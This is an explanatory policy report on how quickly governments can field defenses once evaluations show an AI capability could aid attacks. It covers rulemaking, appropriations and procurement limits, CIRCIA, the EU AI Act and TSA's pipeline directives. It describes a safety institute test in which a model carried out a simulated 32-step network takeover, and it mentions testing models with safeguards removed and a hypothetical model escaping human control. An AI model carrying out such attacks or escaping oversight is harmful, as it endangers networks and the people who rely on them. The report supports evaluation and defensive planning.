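# How fast governments can field defenses against AI-enabled threats: rulemaking, budgets, procurement and emergency powers

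## From an evaluation warning to a working defense

When an AI model makes some kind of attack easier, governments can repair their own computer networks, order companies to close security holes, or pay for new protection such as vaccines and detection systems. They can rarely do any of this immediately, because officials usually need a legal power to act, money approved by a legislature and a contract with a supplier, and each of these normally takes from months to many years to obtain. How well a government can protect people from a new AI capability, which is usually discovered through a test, therefore depends heavily on how soon someone could use it to do harm and how soon officials can get a defense working.

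### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what an AI model could help a particular person or group to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, separates these evaluations from misalignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend. A model that follows instructions can still be dangerous if its user is a criminal. The guide counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Evaluators therefore have to choose a harm and an actor before they start. They then establish what expertise, equipment, money and access that actor already has, and measure what the model adds. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment adds very little for someone without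 centrifuges but more for a state that has them.

In biology, estimates of the threat from AI depend heavily on what a study measures. CSIS cites a study in which people without expert training who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work at the bench. Both results can be true, since writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. But an official who saw only the study of written protocols would worry much more than one who saw both.

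Developers run these tests on their own models, and two governments have set up public bodies that do so too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for cyber skills, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior and the strength of their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. When CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can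 measure what a model can do once someone has bypassed its refusals.

An evaluation gives a government a narrower finding than the word "warning" suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The testers built a simulated company network and set the model a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimated would take a human 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say for sure whether the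 model could break into a well-defended system. They advised organizations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs.

That is a statement about what is possible under stated conditions, with no date, attacker or target. An evaluation warning is a test result of this kind, from which a government learns that a model could materially help someone carry out a serious attack.

### The steps between a warning and a defense

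*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of dealing with such threats into detection, escalation and response. In detection, officials receive information about the threat. In escalation, they recognize the information as threatening and take it to senior officials. In response, the government intervenes in time and to some effect. The paper dates from July 2024, before the events of 2026, and its cases are hypothetical: a model that escapes human control, a foreign state that steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and a publicly released model that helps its users develop biological weapons.

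Some of the gaps the paper describes have since changed. In 2024 an executive order required developers to report safety test results to the federal government, but Wasil and colleagues pointed out that a company had no duty to report a dangerous ability its staff noticed outside a formal test. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and federal testing now rests largely on voluntary agreements. Their concern about escalation still applies. A junior official with an alarming report may not know whom to call, and a senior official may not see why a model that is very good at AI research should count as an emergency.

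The speed of a government's response depends on seven steps: detection, escalation, decision, legal authority, money, contract and deployment. Suppose a test shows that a model can find and exploit flaws in the control software of water utilities. The result must reach a senior official, who decides whether and how the government will act. Lawyers must find a statute that lets an agency take that action; otherwise, the agency must write a new rule or the legislature must pass a new law. Budget staff must find an appropriation, which is a law that lets an agency spend a set amount for a set purpose within a set time. If the plan is to give utilities a monitoring tool, the agency must contract with a firm to supply it, and technicians at each utility must install it and get it running.

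Each step can fail even if the others succeed. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The President had the authority to order this, but the order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

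Someone also has to judge whether a result is serious enough to act on. For cyber skills, the same order gives that judgment to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Participating developers let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. CBS News reported that the White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it on September 10, so outsiders could not easily check the process anyway. The designation only gives the government early access, and officials would still have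 to decide on any defense separately.

Deployment is easy to underrate because it comes after the visible decisions. A software company can write a repair in days, but the flaw stays open on each machine until its administrator installs the repair, and administrators also have to keep their systems running for users. According to a Lawfare article on restricted releases of AI models, the leading models seem to speed up finding flaws much more than writing repairs.

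### Warning time and fielding time

Two intervals start at the evaluation warning. Warning time runs from the warning to the first plausible hostile use of the capability. Fielding time runs from the warning to the moment a defense is working where people need it. A defense is in time only if

fielding time < warning time.

Fielding time is the sum of the steps that have to happen one after another. If nothing can overlap, then

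fielding time = escalation + decision + legal authority + money + contract + deployment.

The sum excludes detection time because detection ends when the warning reaches the government. Slow detection instead shortens the warning time, on the other side of the inequality. If a company's engineers see a capability in March and officials hear of it in May, the government has two fewer months to prepare for an attack in September.

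The closest published idea to warning time is the "adaptation buffer" in Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which is the limited period between the first models with a capability and its wide availability, when society can build up its resilience. Warning time and the buffer can end at different times, because a thief who steals a model can use it before it is widely available, and a novice with a widely available model may still lack a laboratory. Developers can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders access first, though Lawfare notes that this delays the model's benefits for everyone else. Nobody can predict warning time with much confidence. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone fell from 8 months to 4.7 months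 between November 2025 and February 2026, and that two later models then exceeded both trends.

Given that uncertainty, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building test capacity too early. That argument is stronger for cheap preparations than for a large stockpile that may expire before anyone needs it. The paper also acknowledges that real-world barriers, as well as technical potential, determine whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

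Officials can save time by overlapping steps, up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that escalation and decision take one month together, legal authority six, money nine, the contract four and deployment five, for a total of 25 months. If the agency can write its rule while the legislature considers the money, fielding time falls to 19 months. If lawyers then find a shortcut and get the authority in one month instead of six, fielding time is still 19 months, because the contract has to wait for the money. A legal shortcut saves time only when the legal step is holding up the others. If the warning time is a year, rearranging these steps won't be enough, and officials would have to shorten the long steps or finish some of them before the warning comes.

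Many of these steps can overlap. Lawyers can draft an order while evaluators repeat a test, and purchasing staff can write requirements and survey suppliers while the budget is still under discussion. But under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on expending and obligating amounts*, part of the Antideficiency Act, a federal official may not commit the government to a contract or payment before Congress has made an appropriation, unless another law authorizes it. The Code's *Authorization requirement* also bars contracts that are neither authorized by law nor covered by an adequate appropriation, with an exception for the Secretary of Defense.

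The Federal Acquisition Regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires a contracting officer to get written assurance that enough money is available before signing a contract, or else to make the contract expressly conditional on that money. An official may start a contract on next year's money before it is available, but *Contracts conditioned upon availability of funds* (2026), another part of the regulation, limits this to operation, maintenance and continuing services that are necessary for normal operations and that Congress has consistently funded, unless a specific statute allows more. The permitted services include rent and electricity, but not a defense that nobody has bought before. Even an agency with plenty of money may be unable to buy a defense because Congress provided the money for something else.

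The inequality is a simplification because it covers only the first plausible hostile use, and there may be many later ones. A repair that reaches half the country's hospitals after the first attack still protects them from the second. A late defense is therefore still worth finishing, even though the delay is harmful, sometimes terribly so.

### Three kinds of defensive action

The time a government needs to field a defense varies from one defense to another, and depends largely on whether officials want to order others to act, change the government's own systems, or buy or build something new.

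Ordering others to act depends above all on legal authority. The government needs little money and often no contract, because the companies that receive the order do the work and pay for it. If the law already gives the government a clear power, it can issue an order in days. Wasil and colleagues put such an order at the start of their plan for a runaway model, in which the government halts development and secures the weights within 48 hours. That part of the plan does not name the legal power for the order, and orders tend to fail without one. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn that improvised control over model releases, with unknown standards and contested legal authority, is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. After an order, the later steps also depend on the recipient's schedule. A small utility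 that has to replace old equipment must find its own money and supplier, and the defense is not working until the new equipment is in place.

A government usually already has the authority to change its own systems. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow for their own systems. Executive Order 14409 gave it 30 days to release such directives. Agencies can often comply with the staff, budgets and service contracts they already have, so the slow step is the technical work. But these directives don't protect hospitals, banks or power companies outside the government. The order did tell officials to make defensive tools easier to get for local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. That help costs money, however, and the Congressional Research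 Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the part meant for states and local authorities.

Buying or building something new requires every step in the chain, and no step can replace another. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks of early access to Claude Mythos Preview may have been all the defenders of important software needed, since those companies could repair their own code. But vaccines, resilient infrastructure and equipment stockpiles have long lead times, and Congress would have to provide money and hiring powers.

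In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated what governments would need to be able to do in a range of AI crises. They judged that, without specific preparation, a competent government could field only one of the 13 capabilities they rated in time to respond. They treat the results as tentative. The research team did the ratings itself, covering 13 of 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. They also found, provisionally, that biological and cyber crises draw more on existing state capacity than a loss of control over AI would. This finding seems slightly at odds with the long lead times for vaccines, but both can be true. Public health agencies already exist and can start work the day a warning arrives, while the vaccine they would want to hand out may not exist yet.

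## How a regulation is made and why it often takes years

When officials want hospitals, utilities or software companies to do something that no current law requires, an agency usually has to write a regulation, a rule with the force of law issued under a power granted by the legislature. In the standard US process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set that sequence, and later statutes and presidential orders added most of the other steps. A typical rule takes one to several years, and people who study the process disagree about how much of that time is necessary.

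### From a statute to a binding rule

An agency can regulate a subject only if a statute gives it the power. Sometimes Congress orders a rule and sets a deadline. Otherwise the agency has to rely on an older, broader power, which is riskier because a company that dislikes the rule can argue in court that Congress never meant the power to reach that far. Judges have been freer to agree since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

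The agency next decides whether to write a rule at all. Staff gather data, list the options and write a concept document for senior managers to approve, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told GAO that this work has no definite length and is sometimes a major part of the whole rulemaking process. For example, two drinking-water rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on an expert panel that had met years before the agency proposed them.

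Lawyers, economists and subject specialists then draft the rule and a preamble that explains the reasons for it. They also prepare the analyses that other laws require. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, most agencies must weigh its costs and benefits against those of the alternatives. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires them to examine the effects on small organizations. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires public notice and White House approval before an agency collects new information, so it would apply to a rule that makes thousands of companies report cyberattacks. The EPA spent more than $13 million on panels, meetings, travel and analyses for one group of seven water rules. For most of the 16 rules that GAO studied closely, the work before the proposal took at least as long as the work after it.

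Next, a "significant" draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, which generally has 90 days to review it. Significant rules include those with an annual effect of $100 million or more and those that raise novel legal or policy issues, so a first rule on dangerous AI capabilities would almost certainly qualify whatever its cost. OIRA's comments led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules whose reviews GAO tracked. One change required makers of dietary supplements to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three.

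After the White House review, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. Executive Order 12866 recommends a comment period of at least 60 days for most rules. Answering the comments takes much longer than collecting them, because the agency must either change the rule or explain in the final version why it did not. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that they needed about a year and a half from the end of the comment period to the final rule. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finished some rules within six months of proposing them.

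The final draft of a significant rule goes back to OIRA for up to 90 days, during which companies and trade groups can ask for meetings to press their objections. But OIRA has cleared many final rules in just a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Once the agency publishes the rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires at least 30 days before it takes effect, and the Congressional Review Act requires 60 days for a major rule. The agency can also give companies longer to comply. A change of president can add more delay. Every administration that took over from the other party between 1981 and 2009 recommended that agencies postpone the effective dates of rules from its predecessor's last weeks.

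If someone then challenges the rule in court, the court may suspend it while hearing the case, or strike it down and send the agency back to drafting. The risk of a lawsuit also slows the earlier steps, because an agency that expects to defend a rule in court has good reason to answer every serious comment and document every estimate.

The waits with a fixed length take up roughly a fifth of a four-year rulemaking. If both White House reviews use their full 90 days, the comment period lasts 60 days and a major rule waits 60 days to take effect, the total is 300 days, or about ten months. The agency spends the rest of the time gathering data, writing, analyzing and answering comments, or doing other work while the rule waits.

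### How long rules have actually taken

GAO found that 16 rules took an average of just over four years to make, with the fastest taking about a year and the slowest nearly 14. It chose them at random from the major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and asked the agencies when work on each had begun. GAO had to rely on individual cases because agencies kept little systematic data on how long rulemaking took.

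Two other counts rely on the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of the rules that agencies are working on. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), a summary of a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, covers more than 20 years of entries. Economically significant rules, roughly those with an annual effect of at least $100 million, took 2.4 years on average. The average was 3.4 years for those finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those from the first half of 2016. A review in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, found a median of 401 days, or about 13 months, for 361 such rules from 2005 to 2014.

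| Count | Rules included | Start of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 rules from four agencies, finished 2006–2008 | Agency's best estimate of when work began | Mean just over 4 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules over more than 20 years | Taken from Unified Agenda records | Mean 2.4 years; 3.8 years in early 2016 |
| Cato Institute | 361 economically significant rules from 71 agencies and sub-agencies, 2005–2014 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Median 401 days |

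Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. GAO examined four rules from each of four agencies, and the average times were just over one year at the SEC, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The overall average of four years therefore depends on which agencies GAO chose, and GAO cautioned that its sample did not represent all agencies or all rules. The SEC was exempt from White House review at the time, but two 90-day reviews cannot account for a gap of several years. The Cato Institute count covered the whole government, including the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, whose typical major rule took just over a year. That agency updates many of its payment rates by rule every year, and these routine updates are a poor guide to how long a new set of duties would take.

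Measuring from a rule's listing in the Unified Agenda also misses the work officials often do before listing it. The 361 rules included 22 that agencies issued without proposing them first. Many of these were interim final rules, which take effect immediately or almost immediately, with public comment afterward. Excluding the 22 raises the median only to 440 days.

A median also hides the slow cases. In the Cato Institute data, 167 rules took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years and six of those took more than ten. Very long rulemakings raise an average much more than a median. They can also distort a single year's average, because each rule counts in the year an agency finishes it. In 2016, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed a rule on silica dust that had taken more than 19 years. Public Citizen's rising averages may therefore partly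 reflect agencies finishing long-delayed rules at the end of a presidency, when rulemaking tends to speed up.

Litigation explains little of the difference, since both GAO and the Cato analysts measured only up to publication of the final rule. If a court then suspends the rule, it is not yet in force for a company or an attacker, so the real wait can be longer than either figure. The counts also cover only finished rules, so they omit proposals that an agency abandons or has still not finished after five years.

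### The dispute over ossification

Critics who say accumulated procedure has made rulemaking too slow call the problem "ossification." Some of the evidence for their view comes from a Public Citizen report, which found that economically significant rules, which need cost-benefit analysis and often a long White House review, took 41 percent longer than the average rule. Those that began with an advance notice, an extra round of comments before the agency proposes anything, took an average of 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one. When the rule also needed a full study of its effects on small businesses, the average rose to 4.7 years. Michael Tanglis, the report's lead author, warned that a president might soon be unable to finish an economically significant rule within one term.

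These comparisons can't show how much time each step adds. Agencies tend to issue an advance notice when they do not yet know what the rule should look like, so the rules that get this extra step are often ones that would take longer anyway. Some of the 41 percent would remain even if Congress abolished the analyses.

Analysts at the Cato Institute think slow rulemaking is hardly a problem outside a few agencies. OSHA averaged a decade for each of the four major rules it issued in the period they studied, but it expects fierce opposition from industry and moves at a deliberate pace. They argue that a rule gets through when the White House cares about it. Their best example is a pair of laws that Congress passed in 2010 on health insurance and financial regulation, under which the government had issued 61 major final rules by the end of 2012. The example is a good one, but it leaves out the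 rules that agencies were still working on. The analysts also warn against haste, because faster rules come with worse analysis and a weak analysis can lose in court.

Both accounts are clearly political, since one group wants more regulation and the other wants less. GAO's evidence is less partisan and doesn't fully support either side. Most of the 139 major rules it reviewed triggered three sets of analyses and few others. Officials said that the requirements the White House had added since 2003 caused little trouble, and that the two older laws on paperwork and small organizations took more work. This is evidence against the idea that each new requirement adds to the delay. GAO also found that neither the size nor the complexity of a rule explained most of the variation in time, while management priorities, statutory deadlines and the amount of review all made a difference. The procedure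 seems to set a minimum of several months to a year, and most of the time beyond that depends on how much an administration wants the rule and how hard its opponents fight.

An evaluation warning would presumably give a rule higher priority, so the faster figures may be the better guide for a narrow rule with few opponents. But even a rulemaking of 401 days is slow compared with the threat. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would grow about sevenfold in 401 days.

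### The cyber incident reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) removed one common cause of delay by giving the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) clear power to write a rule and a deadline for doing so. The law requires companies and public bodies in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These reports would help the government notice a new kind of attack while it was still spreading. But the reporting requirement doesn't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect.

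President Biden signed CIRCIA on March 15, 2022, and CISA asked the public for information that September, according to the timeline in Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. Congress allowed 24 months for a proposed rule and 18 more for a final one, according to BakerHostetler's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused on Scope and Burden*. CISA published the proposal on April 4, 2024, less than three weeks late. It then missed both the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and a new target of May 2026.

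Congress had left CISA to decide who must report and what counts as an incident, and these proved to be the hard questions. CISA's proposal covered any organization in 16 sectors that was too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that met criteria for their sector. A security executive quoted in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) estimated the total at about 316,000 organizations. CISA received hundreds of comments, many of them requests to narrow the rule or align it with existing reporting duties.

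Some of those objections were about security as well as cost. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes participants who feared that CISA would be overwhelmed by low-value reports, and others who worried about collecting details of many companies' unrepaired weaknesses in one place. The law lets a company skip the report if it sends a substantially similar one to another agency, but CISA's proposal did not name any existing requirement that would qualify.

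The town halls were public meetings that CISA held to hear more objections. The rulemaking process does not require them, according to *CISA Announces Rescheduled Virtual Town Hall Meetings for CIRCIA Rulemaking* (2026), on the law firm blog Byte Back. CISA announced the meetings on February 13, 2026, for March and April. Funding for its parent department lapsed the next day and did not resume until April 30, so CISA moved the meetings to June 15–18, according to its notice in the Federal Register. The lapse delayed the meetings by two or three months, but the legal deadline had already passed four months before the lapse began. EDUCAUSE's *CISA Announces Town Hall Meetings on CIRCIA Regulations*, written for universities, also gave staff cuts at the agency as a reason to expect more delay.

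In July the government set a new target of September, and on October 1 CISA sent the final rule to OIRA, which has until December 30 to complete its 90-day review. The rule was still under review on November 10, when the law was almost 56 months old. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that day that only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA. CISA had taken about 25 months to propose the rule and another 30 to send the final version to OIRA. In most of the rules that GAO studied, the work before the proposal took at least as long as the work after it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the rule was six months overdue and the department responsible for it had no annual appropriation.

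### The European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, a "regulation" is a law that the Parliament and Council pass and that applies directly in every member state. Its closest American counterpart is an act of Congress. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 39 months later, on August 1, 2024. That period includes the time legislators spent on the law, which the American studies leave out.

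The Act's duties apply in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect on February 2, 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, followed on August 2, 2025. The heaviest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing, credit and critical infrastructure. Most of these requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026.

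The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical details were late. To show that a system complies with the law, companies need harmonised standards, which are specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the missing standards and member states that had been slow to name the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the rules. It wanted to tie the starting date to the availability of standards or other tools, but the legislature chose fixed dates. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but if the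 standards are late again, companies will again lack what they need to show compliance.

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, just over eight months after it was proposed and six days before the duties it postponed would have begun. The most important high-risk rules will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

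The delay affected the parts of the Act that require companies to show that their systems are safe enough. Such a duty is harder to enforce until someone has settled how to measure safety, and the same would be true of any rule that required developers to show that a model cannot help an attacker. A company can obey a ban without a technical standard, although it may still dispute what the ban covers. The amending law also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and this ban applied from December 2, 2026, little more than four months after the law took effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

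## Binding rules issued without the usual wait

A US agency can sometimes make a rule binding before it takes public comments, or without taking any. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this in several situations, and Congress has added more in laws about particular agencies and emergencies. These exceptions shorten the procedure but give an agency no new powers.

### The exceptions

In an emergency, agencies rely most on the good cause exception. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and briefly explains why in the rule. Agencies tend to call the procedure impracticable when a legal deadline is close, contrary to the public interest when people are in danger, and unnecessary when the change is minor or the statute leaves them no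 choice.

An agency that finds good cause usually issues an interim final rule, which binds on publication, and promises to answer significant comments in a later version. For a minor change it may use a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. An objection normally forces the agency to withdraw the rule, so determined opponents can usually block it.

An agency that invokes good cause can also skip some of the analysis that slows an ordinary rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), an agency must study a rule's effects on small organizations only if it had to propose the rule first. The Paperwork Reduction Act can still apply. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects pipelines as well as airports, had to seek White House approval to collect information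 under its emergency orders to pipeline companies, according to its *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*.

The 60-day wait for a major rule gives Congress time to reject it, and starts when Congress receives the rule or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. An agency can waive this wait, or the 30-day wait for most other rules, for good cause. Waiving the 30 days is less risky than skipping public comment, because two appeals courts have responded to a wrongful waiver only by postponing the rule for 30 days. GAO (2026), published in April, found that 119 of 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025 had effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day wait.

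The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts rules on some subjects from prior public comment, whether or not there is an emergency. They include military and foreign affairs, an agency's own management, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. In 2021 the Treasury used the exemption for grants when it set the conditions for pandemic aid to state and local governments. A government that pays hospitals or towns to improve their security could attach conditions in the same way, once it had the money. Orders to the government's own offices, such as the directive on installing security updates that CISA issued in 2026, also avoid public comment.

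Congress can waive the procedure for a particular program or agency. The pandemic relief law of 2020 told the Small Business Administration to write the rules for its emergency loans without prior notice. Another law lets TSA issue orders to transportation companies, called "security directives", when it decides it must act immediately. Agencies can also send some orders directly to a company without publishing a rule, such as the letters the Commerce Department uses to restrict exports of particular products.

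### How often agencies skip the proposal

In a study published in August 2026, GAO counted how often agencies use these exceptions. It found 1,177 major rules from January 20, 2013, to January 20, 2025, and examined the 128 that agencies had labeled interim final or direct final and issued without a proposed rule. Two analysts read each rule separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

Of the 128 rules, 116 were interim final rules. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of those (71 percent), a statute other than the Administrative Procedure Act for 53, and one of the exempt subjects for 17, sometimes citing more than one basis for the same rule. For the 82 good-cause rules, agencies gave the public interest as a reason in 75, impracticability in 53, and that comments were unnecessary in 13. Agencies cited the exemption for military or foreign affairs in three rules, one of which was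 about helping service members return to civilian life.

COVID-19 accounted for most of the variation. Agencies issued 55 of the 128 rules in response to the pandemic and cited good cause for 41 of them. The yearly total reached 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, but ranged from 2 to 10 in years outside the pandemic. Agencies can therefore use these powers at scale when they have to, but they rarely use them for major rules in ordinary years.

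The count probably misses some rules, because GAO looked only for those two labels. Its 2012 study found that agencies issued 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without a proposal, while only about 15 percent of major rules were interim final rules. GAO also warned that the pattern may be changing. In April 2025, after the period GAO studied, President Trump told agencies to use good cause, where it applies, to repeal regulations they consider unlawful.

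### What judges accept as good cause

GAO did not assess whether the agencies' claims were justified. Judges decide that when someone sues, and they read the exception narrowly. The classic reason for using it is a threat to life. The Attorney General's manual on the act, written soon after Congress passed it, used immediate safety as an example, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

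Agencies usually win in court when they can point to harm that is already happening. In 1995 a federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration impose safety rules on Hawaiian helicopter tours without first taking public comment, because there had been seven fatal accidents in the previous nine months. In 2021 another appeals court upheld emergency rules that the Federal Communications Commission issued after hurricanes damaged telephone and internet networks.

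Agencies have a harder time defending predictions, especially about what other people will do. In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (1992), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission argued that advance notice of stricter permit rules would make developers rush to build before the rules took effect. The judges rejected this because the commission offered no evidence that developers could or would move that fast. In 2018 and 2021, the government lost similar arguments that announcing changes to asylum rules would cause a surge at the border. In those cases, the court answered that almost any announced rule prompts some people to act before it starts, so accepting that reason alone would let agencies use the exception for almost any rule.

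In a few cases, judges have accepted a prediction as grounds for skipping notice. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, the government issued price controls without notice because sellers could have held back oil or raised prices as soon as they heard of the plan. Judges agreed this was likely. The court in the *Tennessee Gas* case later explained that sellers can change prices quickly, while builders need years to plan a project. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed an emergency vaccination rule for health workers that was meant to blunt an expected winter surge of COVID-19.

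An agency also weakens its case by waiting. Courts have rejected claims of good cause after delays of six to eight months, and in one case two years, because an agency that waits so long has trouble showing that it could not have taken comments. The Supreme Court accepted the two months spent preparing the health worker rule. Understaffing and a tight legal deadline have each failed as reasons on their own, but in 1984 the two together were enough for an Agriculture Department office with three full-time employees and a large set of rules to write.

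If the agency loses, the court usually cancels the rule. The agency can reduce this risk by taking comments after publication and then issuing a final version. Since *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), courts are likely to treat the missing proposal as a harmless error once the agency has done both. A judge could still suspend the rule before then.

### The pipeline directives of 2021

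On May 7, 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines serving the East Coast for about a week. Until then, TSA had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track whether companies followed them. It issued a mandatory security directive on May 27, and it took effect the next day, three weeks after the attack.

TSA relied on a law that lets it skip notice and comment when it decides that a directive must be issued immediately to protect transportation, according to *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) from its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials, including the secretaries of defense and transportation or their deputies, approves it. The board approved this one on July 3. The directive, TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01*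 (2021), applied only to operators that TSA had notified of their critical status. They had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and check their own systems for gaps.

These first duties gave the government information but did not fix any security weaknesses. A second directive required specific protections and took effect on July 26, eleven weeks after the attack. Each directive was set to expire after a year, but TSA kept renewing them. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten directives in the two series by July 2024, and TSA was still seeking approval to collect information under them in January 2026.

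The permanent rule has taken far longer. TSA asked for early comments in 2022 and published its proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), in November 2024, almost three and a half years after the first directive. The comment period closed in February 2025. The rule was still unfinished in late June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), which added that President Trump's orders to cut regulation could delay it further. The proposal would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. TSA probably had less reason to hurry because renewals kept the main duties in force, but those duties depend on officials renewing them each year.

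When TSA planned to extend its orders to railways and airlines, members of the Senate Commerce Committee questioned its use of emergency power without an immediate threat (*Committee Members Raise Concerns About TSA's Rushed Cybersecurity Rules*, 2021). Two railroads later raised the same objection in court. In a supporting brief, two railroad trade associations, ASLRRA and AAR (2024), argued that TSA could use the power only to respond to a discrete event, and that other agencies had regulated cybersecurity through notice and comment. The Coast Guard used notice and comment for its rule on ports and ships, which took effect in July 2025 and gives operators until July 2027 to submit their security plans.

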